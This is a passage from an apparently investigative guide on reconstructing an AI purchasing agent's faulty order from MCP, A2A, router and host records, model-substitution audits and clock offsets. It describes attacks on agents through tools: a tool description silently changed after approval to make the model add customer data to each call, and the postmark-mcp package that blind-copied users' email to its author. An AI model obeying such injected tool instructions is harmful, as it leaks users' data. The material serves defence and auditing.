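The server answers:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
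  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "{\"quantity\": 100, \"unit\": \"crates\"}" }
    ],
    "structuredContent": { "quantity": 100, "unit": "crates" },
    "isError": false,
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/serverInfo": {
        "name": "stock-tool", "version": "5.2"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

Nothing in this answer looks wrong. If the buyer has also kept the last answer from before the change, a comparison reveals the new unit at once:

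```diff
- "structuredContent": { "quantity": 10, "unit": "pallets" }
+ "structuredContent": { "quantity": 100, "unit": "crates" }
- "name": "stock-tool", "version": "5.1"
+ "name": "stock-tool", "version": "5.2"
```

The request identifier, `id`, links the answer to the call, but it is a poor key for searching a log. MCP only requires a sender to avoid reusing the `id` of a request that is still waiting for an answer, so every run of the buyer's agent could have a call numbered 2. The standard fields in these two messages don't include a time, so it has to come from whichever log stored the message. Each program reports its own name and version, and the protocol does not verify them.

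The server sends the answer both as structured data and as text, which MCP recommends so that older programs can read it. The capture doesn't show which copy the buyer's software passed to the model, but the request to the model would.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) also recommends that clients check structured answers against the tool's output schema. This answer would pass, because the schema accepts any text as a unit. If the schema had allowed only "pallets", a client still using that schema would have rejected "crates". But the operator would probably have changed the schema along with the unit, and a client with the new schema would have accepted the answer.

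MCP reports failures in two ways. If an agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, the server returns an `error` object with a numeric code, in this case -32602. If the tool exists but fails, perhaps because a date is in the past, the server returns an ordinary result with `isError` set to true. An investigator who searches a log only for `error` objects will miss the second kind.

### Grouping calls and spotting repeats

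Older MCP servers could also give each client a session identifier. In an example from Model Context Protocol (2026), every later request in the session has to carry this identifier in a header, so investigators can easily group the calls. The July version removed session identifiers. A server that needs to keep state between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, now returns an identifier for that state, and the model includes it in later calls. The Agentic AI Foundation considers this better for auditing because the identifier appears in the call's arguments. The stock tool keeps no state between calls, so its operator would have to group the buyer's calls by key and trace identifier.

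One step can also leave two calls on record. If the connection breaks before the answer arrives, the client has to resend the request with a new ID, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog. Asking twice about a shortage does no harm, but if the tool places orders, the server may have carried out both calls. The investigator should compare the arguments of the two calls and look for an answer to the first before concluding that the model called the tool twice.

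Gateways may record less than either end of the connection. The July version puts the method and the tool's name in HTTP headers so that a gateway can route a request without reading its contents. A gateway that logs only headers would record the agent's call to `get_shortage` but not the item or the unit.

### An order between two agents

Before ordering, the buyer's agent fetches the supplier's agent card from a fixed address on the supplier's website. The card lists the skills of the supplier's agent, the addresses where it accepts messages, and its version. The buyer should save a copy of the card it used, because the supplier can replace the one on the website. A signature on the card would help only if the buyer still had that copy.

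The agent then sends the order as an A2A message, shortened here:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-4821-3",
    "parts": [{ "text": "Please supply 100 pallets of item A-17." }]
  }
}
```

The supplier's agent creates a task, accepts the order and returns:

```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "task-5d1",
    "contextId": "ctx-77",
    "status": {
      "state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED",
      "timestamp": "2026-10-13T08:02:41Z"
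    },
    "artifacts": [{
      "artifactId": "confirmation",
      "parts": [{ "text": "Order 58213 accepted: 100 pallets of item A-17." }]
    }]
  }
}
```

The supplier's agent generates the task identifier, which is unique to this task. The context identifier groups related tasks and messages, so the investigator can use it to find, for example, an earlier exchange about delivery dates. An artifact is something the task produced, in this case the confirmation. "Completed" means only that the supplier's agent finished the task, so the quantity could still be wrong.

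These identifiers apply only to the exchange between one pair of agents. According to MuleSoft's *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks*, each intermediate agent that receives a request generates its own task and context identifiers. If the supplier's agent had asked a warehouse agent to reserve the goods, the warehouse's records would contain different identifiers, and only the supplier could connect the two tasks.

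A task can also include a message history, which may be incomplete. According to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the remote agent decides which messages to keep there, and messages from before the task was created may be missing. The task above has no history, so it contains the supplier's confirmation but not the buyer's order. For simple requests, an agent may reply with a message without creating a task.

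The status is similarly limited, since the fields listed in Google Cloud's *Task* include the current status but no list of earlier ones. To learn that the supplier's agent had paused to ask a question, the investigator needs the updates that agent sent while working. A buyer can receive these over an open connection or have the supplier's agent send them to a web address. A buyer that loses its connection may miss some updates. Those sent to a web address may arrive more than once, so a repeated "completed" does not prove there were two orders. By default, an ordinary A2A request returns only when the task has finished or needs input, so a buyer that relies on this may have recorded only the final state.

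If the buyer has lost its task identifiers, it can ask the supplier's agent for a list of its tasks. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that this feature is new in version 1.0 of A2A. The list omits artifacts unless the investigator requests them. MCP's extension for long-running calls, however, no longer lets a client list its tasks, so a buyer that uses it has to save each task identifier when it arrives.

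### What each protocol requires companies to keep

| | MCP 2026-07-28 | A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Required | An answer repeats the request's identifier; each request includes the protocol version | The remote agent gives each new task a unique identifier and returns it |
| Recommended | Clients log tool use "for audit purposes"; both sides name their software | Servers log system errors; agents document when they delete or expire a context |
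| Left open | What to log and for how long; whether the server keeps calls and results | Which messages an agent keeps; when it deletes finished tasks |

The protocols' requirements cover what messages contain during an exchange. Their provisions on storage are mostly recommendations, so the buyer, the stock-tool operator and the supplier could all follow the protocols and still have no record of the messages a week later. A2A recommends logging system errors, but the order for 100 pallets caused none, so following that recommendation would not have helped.

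A2A's separate guidance for companies goes further and recommends that both client and server keep detailed logs, with task identifiers and trace context in each entry. Those fields would be enough to match the buyer's records with the supplier's, but the guidance is only advice, so the buyer cannot assume that the supplier followed it. The buyer could require the same fields and a retention period in the supply contract.

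MCP's logging feature might have helped the buyer. It lets a server send log messages to the client while answering a call, and one severity level, "notice", is meant for events such as configuration changes. The stock-tool operator could have used it to announce the new unit. However, the server can send these messages only if the client asked for them in that call, and the client can discard them. MCP's maintainers deprecated the feature in July, but it stays in the specification for at least twelve months from then, according to Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026).

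According to the official Python package's documentation, "nothing in-protocol replaces" the old feature. Servers built with the package now write ordinary logs on their own side, where the caller cannot see them. By default, the package also produces tracing spans for every message, which help if the operator stores them. The change makes sense for engineers, who already have better logging tools, but it makes the buyer more dependent on the operator's cooperation.

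### Proposed audit extensions

Google's *A2A Extensions* describes a traceability extension for A2A. With it, an agent produces a structured log, called a `ResponseTrace`, that lists in order the operations it performed. For the purchasing error, such a log might show whether the supplier's agent called anything to check the quantity before accepting. Google presents the extension as one already in use, but A2A does not require it. An agent's card shows which extensions it supports, and the other side chooses which to use, so the buyer can ask for a trace only if the supplier offers one. The supplier also writes the trace itself. Many suppliers may prefer not to offer traces, because a trace would reveal how their agents work.

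For MCP, the closest proposal is SEP-1763, filed in November 2025. It describes a framework for interceptors, which are programs placed in the path of messages to control and record what an agent does. WorkOS, a company that sells login and access software, reports that the proposal was still a draft in August 2026, with its own working group, and that developers are already building production systems on the pattern. An investigator may therefore find interceptor logs, but their format will probably differ between companies until the proposal is final.

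### Gaps in a complete capture

Suppose the buyer saved every MCP and A2A message from that morning. The investigator would see the stock tool return "100 crates" and, shortly afterwards, the agent order "100 pallets". The mistake happened between those two messages, during a request to a language model, and neither protocol covers such requests. The saved messages would not include the model's name or any explanation of why it chose to call the stock tool or place the order.

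The capture also does not show why the stock tool's answer changed. The operator might have changed the unit on purpose, connected the tool to another database, or introduced a bug, and the buyer could have received the same bytes in each case. Only the operator's change log can show which of these happened.

MCP recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that applications ask for confirmation, but a call also has no standard field for the person's name or decision. A server can pause a call and ask the user a question. The client then repeats the call with the answer attached, such as `"action": "accept"`. This shows that the buyer's software sent an acceptance, but not necessarily that a person read the question. For purchases, a signed AP2 payment mandate can provide some of the missing evidence of approval.

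The capture may not show which description of the tool the model had read. A call contains the tool's name but no version or fingerprint of its description, and the client may be using a stored copy. The server suggests how long the client can reuse a stored list of tools. In one of MCP's examples the period is five minutes, so for five minutes after a change one agent could be using the old description and another the new one. The buyer can fix this on its own by keeping one full copy of each distinct tool entry and saving the entry's hash with every call to that tool.

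### Tools that change after approval

Such hashes also help when an operator changes a tool's description after someone at a company has read it, found it harmless and approved it. The new description might add an instruction to include customer data in every call. Because the tool's name is the same, a client that remembers approvals by name does not ask again, and the model reads the new instruction as part of its input. MCP allows the set of tools to change at any time. The server should notify clients that have subscribed to such changes, but the notification indicates only that the list has changed, and a dishonest operator could withhold it.

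As a safeguard, a client can compare each new entry with the approved one and ask a person for approval again if they differ. This check would not have caught the stock tool's new unit, because the operator changed the tool's answers but not its description. It probably would not have caught a real attack in September 2025 either.

Someone published a package called `postmark-mcp` on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. It let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. According to Koi Security, which discovered the attack, the author had copied the code from Postmark's genuine repository. Line 231, added in version 1.0.16, sent the author a blind copy of every email.

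If a user had captured the MCP messages, they would presumably have looked normal. The agent asked the tool to send an email to a customer, and the tool reported success. The server added the extra recipient after it had received the call, and since Koi Security found only one new line, the description had probably not changed. Investigators established the facts from other records:

| Record | What it established |
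|---|---|
| The package's code, version by version | The blind copy first appeared in 1.0.16 |
| The registry's publication dates | When users could first have installed that version |
| Postmark's own publishing records | Postmark had not released the package |
| Each user's email logs | Whether that user's messages had gone to the attacker |

The harmless versions of the package were available for about two days before the malicious one. A timeline by the security company Snyk, on DEV Community, dates the first version to September 15, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates version 1.0.16 to September 17. Two accounts of the incident suggest a longer period: Postmark said that the attacker had "built trust over 15 versions", and Koi Security described a tool that had become part of developers' daily work. Snyk found the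 package gone from npm on September 25, and the next day a public record of malicious packages, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), confirmed that version 1.0.16 introduced the malicious code.

The number of people the attack affected is harder to determine. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* reported 1,500 downloads a week, but downloads do not show whether anyone sent email with the package or which version they used. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) advised anyone who had installed it since mid-September to assume exposure, replace any credentials sent through it, and search their email logs for blind copies to the attacker's domain. These logs were the best evidence for an individual company because they recorded what the tool had sent, regardless of what it had reported to the agent.

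Users of `postmark-mcp` had installed the server's code, so anyone who still had a copy could compare it with an earlier version. The buyer in the purchasing error has no code to compare, because the stock tool runs on its operator's machines. The buyer can still save the tool's answers and the version number the server reports, and raise an alert when either changes unexpectedly. A check that stopped orders whenever the unit differed from the previous answer would have held the order for 100 pallets until somebody looked at it.

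## Finding out which model answered

MCP and A2A messages don't name the model, so the investigator has to look for it in the records of the call to the model. The outgoing request is unreliable evidence because the model it names may not be the one that answered. In the purchasing error, the buyer's software requested its usual model, and a log of outgoing requests would name only that one.

### Why the requested name can be wrong

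A request may identify the model by an alias, which the provider can point at a newer model at any time. OpenRouter uses aliases such as `~anthropic/claude-sonnet-latest` in its examples. If a log from October contains only this alias, somebody still has to find out which model it stood for then. A dated name such as `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11` avoids the problem.

Several hosts may also offer the same model. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, the router by default picks a host at random for each request, favoring those that do better on price, speed and reliability. Follow-up requests in a conversation stay with one host while it has the earlier text in its cache. Otherwise, two identical requests a minute apart can go to different companies.

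These companies may not all run the model in exactly the same way. Some hosts quantize a model, which means storing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) with less precision to save memory. OpenRouter's customers can set a filter that restricts their requests to certain levels of precision. Hosts also choose settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that hosts usually don't document these choices.

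Finally, a provider may sell one model and deliberately run a cheaper one.

### The router's record of the fallback

OpenRouter can attach an account of its routing to each response, described in OpenRouter's *Router Metadata*. If the buyer's router used a similar format, the response that led to the faulty order might have contained this:

```json
{
  "id": "gen-7c20e4",
  "model": "examplehost/fallback-model",
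  "router_metadata": {
    "requested": "examplehost/usual-model",
    "strategy": "fallback",
    "attempt": 2,
    "attempts": [
      { "provider": "ExampleHost",
        "model": "examplehost/usual-model", "status": 503 },
      { "provider": "ExampleHost",
        "model": "examplehost/fallback-model", "status": 200 }
    ]
  }
}
```

The buyer asked for its usual model, the host answered with code 503 (temporarily unavailable), and the second attempt succeeded with the fallback model.

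OpenRouter includes this metadata only if the customer asks for it in a request header. The company labels the feature experimental and warns that fields may change meaning without notice, so a customer should save the whole object instead of selected fields.

The metadata can also show whether the request was changed. OpenRouter can compress a long conversation before passing it on, and the metadata in its sample response records a reduction from 42 messages to 30. If a router had cut the word "crates", the buyer's log would still show that the agent had sent the unit. With only that log, the investigator would wrongly conclude that the model had ignored it.

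A buyer that didn't ask for the metadata can look up a record of the response by its generation identifier, the `id` in the first line. According to OpenRouter's *Get request & usage metadata for a generation*, the record includes the model, the host, the cost, every fallback attempt, and the host's own identifier for the response. The investigator can give the host that identifier to ask about the right request.

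When OpenRouter answers from a cache, no model runs for that request, and OpenRouter omits the routing metadata. A newer field in the generation record gives the identifier of the original response, which is the one to investigate.

| Record | Who can vouch for it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Name in the request | The buyer | Which model answered |
| Name in the response | The router, or the host if the buyer calls it directly | The precision of the weights, the settings |
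| List of attempts | The router | Whether the host ran the model it reported |
| The host's identifier for the response | The host, while it keeps a matching record | Whether that record is accurate |
| Backend fingerprint | The host | What changed in the host's setup |
| The charge | The router | Which of two equally priced models ran |

A backend fingerprint is a short code that some hosts return with a response and change when they change their serving setup. OpenRouter's generation record has no field for the fingerprint or for the precision of the weights. The buyer would therefore have to save the fingerprint from the response, if the router passed it on.

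The charge is a useful check because OpenRouter bills for the model that finally answered. Token counts can also help, because model families split text into tokens differently. An investigator with the saved request can count its tokens under each model's rules and compare the results with the count the host reported. The counts won't match exactly because hosts add some hidden formatting, and they may not distinguish two models from one family, which can split text the same way.

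In the purchasing error, the router's operator has no obvious reason to report a fallback that didn't happen, and the host's record of one failed and one successful request would confirm that it did. This is enough to establish which model answered, but not whether the usual model would have ordered correctly.

### When the host switches models

A model host can also switch models itself. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that if a safety classifier declines a request, the customer can have Anthropic retry it on another Claude model within the same call. The response names the model that produced the returned message, marks the handoff and lists each attempt. Overloads and server errors don't trigger this switch.

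OpenRouter also accepts a setting named `fallbacks`, but it processes the setting itself and switches models after its usual errors. An investigator who finds this setting in the buyer's code therefore has to check which company received the request.

After a switch, Anthropic sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those responses carry no handoff marker, because no model declined the requests. The investigator has to read the model's name and the list of attempts instead.

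A switch can also happen partway through a response that Anthropic sends piece by piece. The first piece names the requested model, and the fallback model then continues the text. A company that logs the model's name only from the first piece would credit the whole response to a model that wrote just the beginning. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, automatically records which model served each response, according to the institute's *Fallbacks*.

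Users may learn only from a log that their model was switched. In February 2026, someone who had chosen GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's coding agent noticed that it had become slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logging and found `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11` in the model field, according to the anonymous post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). A thread on OpenAI's forum, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, quotes a plan to notify users whose requests were rerouted because of cybersecurity checks. One anonymous post is little evidence of how often this happened, but it shows that the model field can correctly identify the model even if the user's screen shows the wrong name.

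### Comparing an endpoint with the real model

All of these records come from the companies that handled the request. If the investigator doubts them, the remaining option is to test the endpoint, the address at which a company offers a model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test that needs only the text of the responses.

The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how similar the responses are. For two responses to the same prompt, the similarity is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic, an estimate of what statisticians call the maximum mean discrepancy, combines three averages:

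D = (average similarity within the trusted set) + (average similarity within the endpoint's set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

Suppose the trusted model always answers "10 pallets", the endpoint always answers "100 pallets", and each word counts as one token. Two responses from the same source match in both positions, and two responses from different sources match only in the second, so D = 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2. If the endpoint also answered "10 pallets", D would be 2 + 2 − 2 × 2 = 0.

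Real models vary their answers, so D will rarely be zero even if the endpoint runs the advertised model. To see how large D gets by chance, the auditor can mix the two sets of answers, divide them at random into two new sets and recompute D, perhaps a thousand times. If only 1% of the random divisions give a value at least as large as the original, chance is an unlikely explanation.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten responses to each, the test detected the typical quantized or watermarked version of a model in 77.4% of trials. It detected every replacement of one model with another, except between some closely related Llama models, where it detected about three in four.

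Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints that nine companies ran for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released, some by as much as a different model would. The test can't distinguish deliberate substitution from quantization or a badly implemented setting. Auditing one endpoint cost less than a dollar. The models are now old and the hosts may have changed their setups since, but the test is still in use.

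### How providers and settings defeat the tests

Cai, Shi and colleagues tried to defeat this test and several others in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). They trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from that of its quantized version, but the classifiers did no better than chance. Asking a model for its name also failed, because a hidden instruction can make it give another name.

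Their results for Gao and colleagues' test were much weaker than the original ones. For smaller models, the test detected quantization in fewer than 20% of trials, even when the quantized version gave every answer. It worked better for larger models, but did no better than chance when the quantized version gave only a fifth of the answers. The two papers used similar prompts and lengths, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a published detection rate will hold for another model.

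A dishonest provider can also recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. An auditor can make this harder by using prompts that look like the customer's ordinary work, which for the buyer would be stock reports.

A stronger method compares the probabilities that the model assigned to each token, since even small changes in the weights alter them. But the auditor needs a copy of the weights and a host that discloses the probabilities, and a host can stop disclosing them.

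Later work has tried to reduce the number of queries. One method, the rank-based uniformity test, needs one response per prompt from the endpoint and typically 100 from a local copy, according to *DiFR* (2025). The auditor checks where the endpoint's response ranks among the probabilities the local copy assigns. If the two models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly over many prompts.

Legitimate changes to settings remain a common source of false alarms. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents a low-cost audit for routers and gateways that flagged 78% of complete model swaps and only 8% of small temperature changes. However, the audit also flagged 61% of cases in which the same model used a different level of reasoning effort, so the results don't fully support the paper's conclusion that the audit is specific to substitution. A flag from this audit would be weak evidence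 of a swap unless the host could show that the effort setting had stayed the same.

### Resellers that misstate their models

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent audit of resellers, found a lot of apparent model substitution. It studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without disclosing where they send the requests. This excludes routers like OpenRouter that disclose their routing. Zhang and colleagues identified 17 such services, which 187 research papers had used, and tested 24 endpoints from three of them between September and December 2025.

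LLMmap identifies a model by sending it carefully chosen questions and finding the closest match for its answers in a database of known models. Of the 24 endpoints tested with it, 11 (45.83%) matched a different model from the one advertised. Three more matched the right model but with unusually large deviations. An endpoint's price did not predict how much accuracy it lost.

To measure the tools' error rates, Zhang and colleagues built six endpoints, three that served the advertised model and three that substituted another. LLMmap falsely reported a substitution in 3% of trials and missed one in 5%. Gao and colleagues' test had a false-alarm rate of about 5% and a miss rate of about 19%.

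How much a match proves also depends on how common substitution is. Suppose that one endpoint in 100 is dishonest and an auditor uses LLMmap on all of them. The share of accused endpoints that are really dishonest is

(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.03) ≈ 0.24

so about three accusations in four would be wrong. If half of the endpoints were dishonest, as may be realistic for shadow APIs, about 97% of the accusations would be right. The same result should therefore worry a customer of an unknown reseller more than a customer of a large host.

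A match can also misidentify the substitute. At two resellers, the endpoint sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can perform about as well as the original on standard tests. It seems more likely that a stronger model was answering and GLM-4-9B was just the closest entry in the database.

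An investigator who checks only a model's identity can also miss a large drop in its performance. All three resellers' endpoints for Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, but their accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues guess that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or turned off.

### From an endpoint to one past response

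These tests all describe an endpoint at the time of the test, but the buyer wants to know which model produced one response on the morning of the order. Hosts update models, and resellers change their sources. Zhang and colleagues warn that an endpoint that passes once may behave differently later.

Even a test at the right moment wouldn't show which model wrote a particular response if the provider mixes models. *API-TAIL* describes a provider that sends each request to a cheaper model with a small, fixed probability. If an investigator knew that this probability was 20%, there would be a 20% chance that the cheaper model had written the buyer's response, and further tests wouldn't change that.

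A saved response is itself some evidence of which model wrote it. If the advertised model's weights are public, an auditor can run the model and calculate how probable each token of the response was. This could work for a long report, but not for a response as short as "Order 100 pallets", which many models could plausibly have written.

The evidence would be better if the host had saved the random seed, the starting number for the random choices a model makes as it writes. *DiFR* notes that the usual tests compare distributions of responses and don't use a shared seed. With the seed, the settings and the same weights, an auditor could rerun the request and compare the result token by token. Small differences would remain, though. Even with randomness turned off, Cai and colleagues never got an exact match in 100 queries between their own copy of the model and the commercial services.

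Most audits also let the auditor choose the prompts, which an investigator of a past event cannot do. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) instead assumes that the auditor arrives after the event, controls neither the prompts nor the settings, and sees only the summaries of the model's reasoning that hosts show to users. Companies that want this kind of audit to be possible later should save those summaries with the responses.

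The buyer could also prepare for an inquiry by collecting a few hundred responses to fixed prompts every month. Gao and colleagues' test can compare an endpoint's current responses with its earlier ones, so the buyer could find out, without the model's weights, whether the endpoint had changed between the last good order and the bad one.

### Anthropic's misrouted requests

A provider with full access to its own systems can take weeks to discover that it has been serving a model badly. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. Anthropic eventually found three bugs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes them.

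The first bug sent some requests to the wrong servers. At its worst, during one hour on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A configuration error on one type of chip began corrupting the output of three models on August 25. The corruption lasted four days in two of the models and until September 2 in the third. A fault in a compiler, the software that prepares the model's code for the chips, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

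Anthropic serves Claude on three hardware platforms, and each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on each platform, so users' reports didn't point to any one cause. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* dates the start of the decline to early August and reports that Anthropic admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. Anthropic announced that it had identified the causes on September 12 and closed the incident on September 17, according to its *Model output quality* (2025).

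The model field would presumably have been correct throughout, since the faults lay in the servers and software that ran the models. An outside test would probably have had trouble detecting them too, since the one Cai and colleagues tried failed when altered responses made up 20% of the total. An investigator with a strange response from late August 2025 would have needed to know which server and chip produced it, which only Anthropic could have known. Asking a host to preserve the server's identity along with the model's name is therefore worthwhile, even when nobody disputes the name.

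### Signed receipts and attested hardware

A host could give its customers better evidence by signing a receipt for each response. The receipt would contain hashes of the request and the response, the exact model version, a hash of the weights, the settings and the time. Signing takes very little computation. The larger drawback for the host is commercial, because receipts would show customers how often it changes its models or their precision. A receipt proves only what the host stated at the time. The host could lie in a receipt, just as it could in the model field, but it could not change its account after an incident. Cai and colleagues call for standard protocols of this kind.

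Hardware attestation would make it harder for a host to lie about which model it ran. The host runs the model in a protected area of the processor, known as a trusted execution environment. The hardware hashes the software and weights in that area, then signs the hashes with a key that the host cannot read. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with published ones. Nvidia offers this on its recent Hopper and Blackwell AI chips.

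Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slowed a small Llama model on one chip. With 64 requests at a time, the protected version produced about 3% fewer tokens per second and took 16% longer to begin answering. With a single request, it produced 15% fewer tokens per second. Busy hosts, which handle many requests at once, could probably accept the slowdown, although it might be different for a large model spread over many chips.

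Adoption is a bigger obstacle than speed. The host has to offer attestation, and outsiders have to be able to inspect the software it runs, or the hashes mean little. For a closed model, a customer could verify that today's weights are the same as yesterday's but would still have to trust the company about what they are. The customer must also trust the chip's maker. Cryptographic proofs of the computation would remove that need, but they are far too slow for large models. In a 2022 study that Gao and colleagues cite, one proof took 41 minutes for an image model with 68 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a language model's size.

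Attestation also has to cover the individual response. If it shows only what a server had loaded when it started, the buyer still can't prove that its request went to that server. The protected software would have to sign each response, and the buyer would have to keep the signature.

None of this is needed to explain the order for 100 pallets, since the router and the host have no reason to dispute the fallback. The buyer would gain more from easier steps, such as turning on the router's metadata, saving complete responses, and removing the fallback model from requests that can lead to an order. If the agent's usual model were then unavailable, the agent would get an error and the crates would arrive a little later.

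## Putting events in order when clocks disagree

The router's records show which model answered, but the investigator also needs to know what happened before that answer. If the stock tool had reported "100 crates" only after the agent sent the order, the new unit could not have caused the mistake. Each organization dates its entries by its own clock, and the clocks can differ by more than the few seconds the purchase took.

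For easier arithmetic, suppose that the buyer's agent called the stock tool at exactly 10:00:00 by the buyer's clock instead of at 08:02. An investigator who merges three companies' logs and sorts the entries by time, in seconds after 10:00:00, gets this list:

```
0.000  buyer     sends the call to the stock tool
0.900  buyer     receives "100 crates"
1.900  supplier  receives the order for 100 pallets
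2.100  supplier  accepts the order
2.400  buyer     sends the order
2.800  buyer     receives the acceptance
3.100  tool      receives the call
3.800  tool      replies "100 crates"
```

The supplier seems to accept the order before the buyer sends it, which is impossible. But an investigator who had only the supplier's and the tool operator's logs would see nothing wrong. In those logs, the supplier accepted an order at 2.100 and the tool reported a shortage at 3.800, so the report would appear to have come too late to matter.

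### What a timestamp can get wrong

The *offset* is the difference between two clocks at the same moment, and *drift* is the change in that difference when one clock runs faster than the other. *Internet Time Synchronization* (Mills, 1991) distinguishes setting clocks to the same time from making them run at the same rate. An uncorrected clock that runs fast by 100 parts per million gains 8.6 seconds a day, but only a tenth of a millisecond during a one-second tool call. Drift therefore hardly matters during the purchase, but it makes an offset measured a week later poor evidence of the offset that morning.

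*Resolution* is the smallest step that a clock can distinguish. Mills and Venters give a typical range from a few nanoseconds to tens of milliseconds, depending on the operating system and hardware. Logs can be much coarser, because software may drop fractions of a second. The supplier's log line for the order showed only whole seconds. At that resolution, its receipt of the order at 10:00:01.900 and its acceptance at 10:00:02.100 would appear as 10:00:01 and 10:00:02, a full second apart instead of 0.2 seconds.

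Even with a perfect clock, people can misread which moment a timestamp marks. One program logs a call when the call starts, and another logs it when the call ends. A log store may add the time it received the entry, which could be a minute later if programs send entries in batches. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, points out that the "receipt" of a message can mean either that the computer registered its arrival or that a program began to handle it, and that the choice can change the order of events.

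EU rules for securities trading use separate fields for separate moments. The record of a bond trade in the EU's planned common data feed has one time for the trade and four more for when each of two successive intermediaries received and published it. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... supplementing Regulation (EU) No 600/2014* (2025), trading venues and their members must also be able to identify the exact point at which their systems apply a timestamp. An investigator should ask the stock-tool operator at what point its system does this.

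### Calculating the offset from the logs

Computers commonly set their clocks over the internet with the Network Time Protocol (NTP). One computer sends a message to another and gets a reply, which produces four timestamps:

- T1: the first computer sends its message
- T2: the second receives it
- T3: the second replies
- T4: the first receives the reply

The first computer reads T1 and T4 from its own clock, and the second reads T2 and T3 from its own. Mills (2010), in *NTPv4 Specification*, gives these formulas for the second clock's offset from the first and for the round-trip delay:

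offset = ½ × [(T2 − T1) + (T3 − T4)]

delay = (T4 − T1) − (T3 − T2)

A tool call also has a sending and a receipt in each direction, so an investigator can apply the formulas to old logs. For the stock tool,

offset = ½ × [(3.100 − 0.000) + (3.800 − 0.900)] = ½ × (3.1 + 2.9) = 3.0

delay = (0.900 − 0.000) − (3.800 − 3.100) = 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2

The tool's clock was 3.0 seconds ahead of the buyer's, and the messages spent 0.2 seconds in transit. For the supplier,

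offset = ½ × [(1.900 − 2.400) + (2.100 − 2.800)] = ½ × (−0.5 − 0.7) = −0.6

delay = (2.800 − 2.400) − (2.100 − 1.900) = 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2

so the supplier's clock was 0.6 seconds behind. Subtracting each offset from that party's times converts them to the buyer's clock:

| Event | Time in the party's own log | Time by the buyer's clock |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer sends the tool call | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Tool receives it | 3.100 | 0.100 ± 0.1 |
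| Tool replies "100 crates" | 3.800 | 0.800 ± 0.1 |
| Buyer receives the reply | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Buyer sends the order | 2.400 | 2.400 |
| Supplier receives it | 1.900 | 2.500 ± 0.1 |
| Supplier accepts | 2.100 | 2.700 ± 0.1 |
| Buyer receives the acceptance | 2.800 | 2.800 |

The tool answered about 1.6 seconds before the agent sent the order, so the new unit could have influenced it.

The formula assumes that messages take equally long in both directions. If they don't, the result is wrong by half the difference. For example, if the call took 0.05 seconds to reach the tool and the reply took 0.15, the tool's clock was 3.05 seconds ahead instead of 3.0. In the worst case, one direction accounts for the whole 0.2 seconds, and the error is 0.1. Mani, Cao and colleagues (2020) show that unequal paths cause such errors even under idealized conditions. Repeating the measurement doesn't remove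 the error if the paths are unequal in the same way every time, but a faster exchange limits it. If another call that morning had a total delay of only 0.04 seconds, the investigator could use it to determine the offset to within 0.02 seconds.

The limit of half the delay holds even if the tool logged the receipt a little late, because the formula counts the unlogged waiting as delay. It fails if the tool logged its reply after the buyer had received it. If the tool wrote that entry half a second after replying, at 4.300, the delay would come out as 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3 seconds, and a negative delay is a sign that something is wrong. Drift can also make the delay negative, but only slightly. In Mills' example, a difference of 100 parts per million over 64 seconds gives −6.4 milliseconds. A shorter lag in logging could leave the delay positive, and the investigator would underestimate the error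 without noticing.

The buyer exchanged no messages directly with the model host, so the investigator converts the host's times by adding the router's offset from the buyer to the host's offset from the router. The investigator also adds the two offsets' maximum errors together. Knowing the offsets also lets investigators use much narrower time windows to match records that share no identifier.

### Finding the order without clocks

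A message cannot arrive before somebody sends it, so an investigator can work out much of the order of events without measuring any clock offset. In Lamport's definition, one event *happened before* another if it came earlier in the same process, or if it was the sending of a message and the other was the receipt of that message. If A happened before B and B happened before C, then A also happened before C. Two events are *concurrent* if neither happened before the other.

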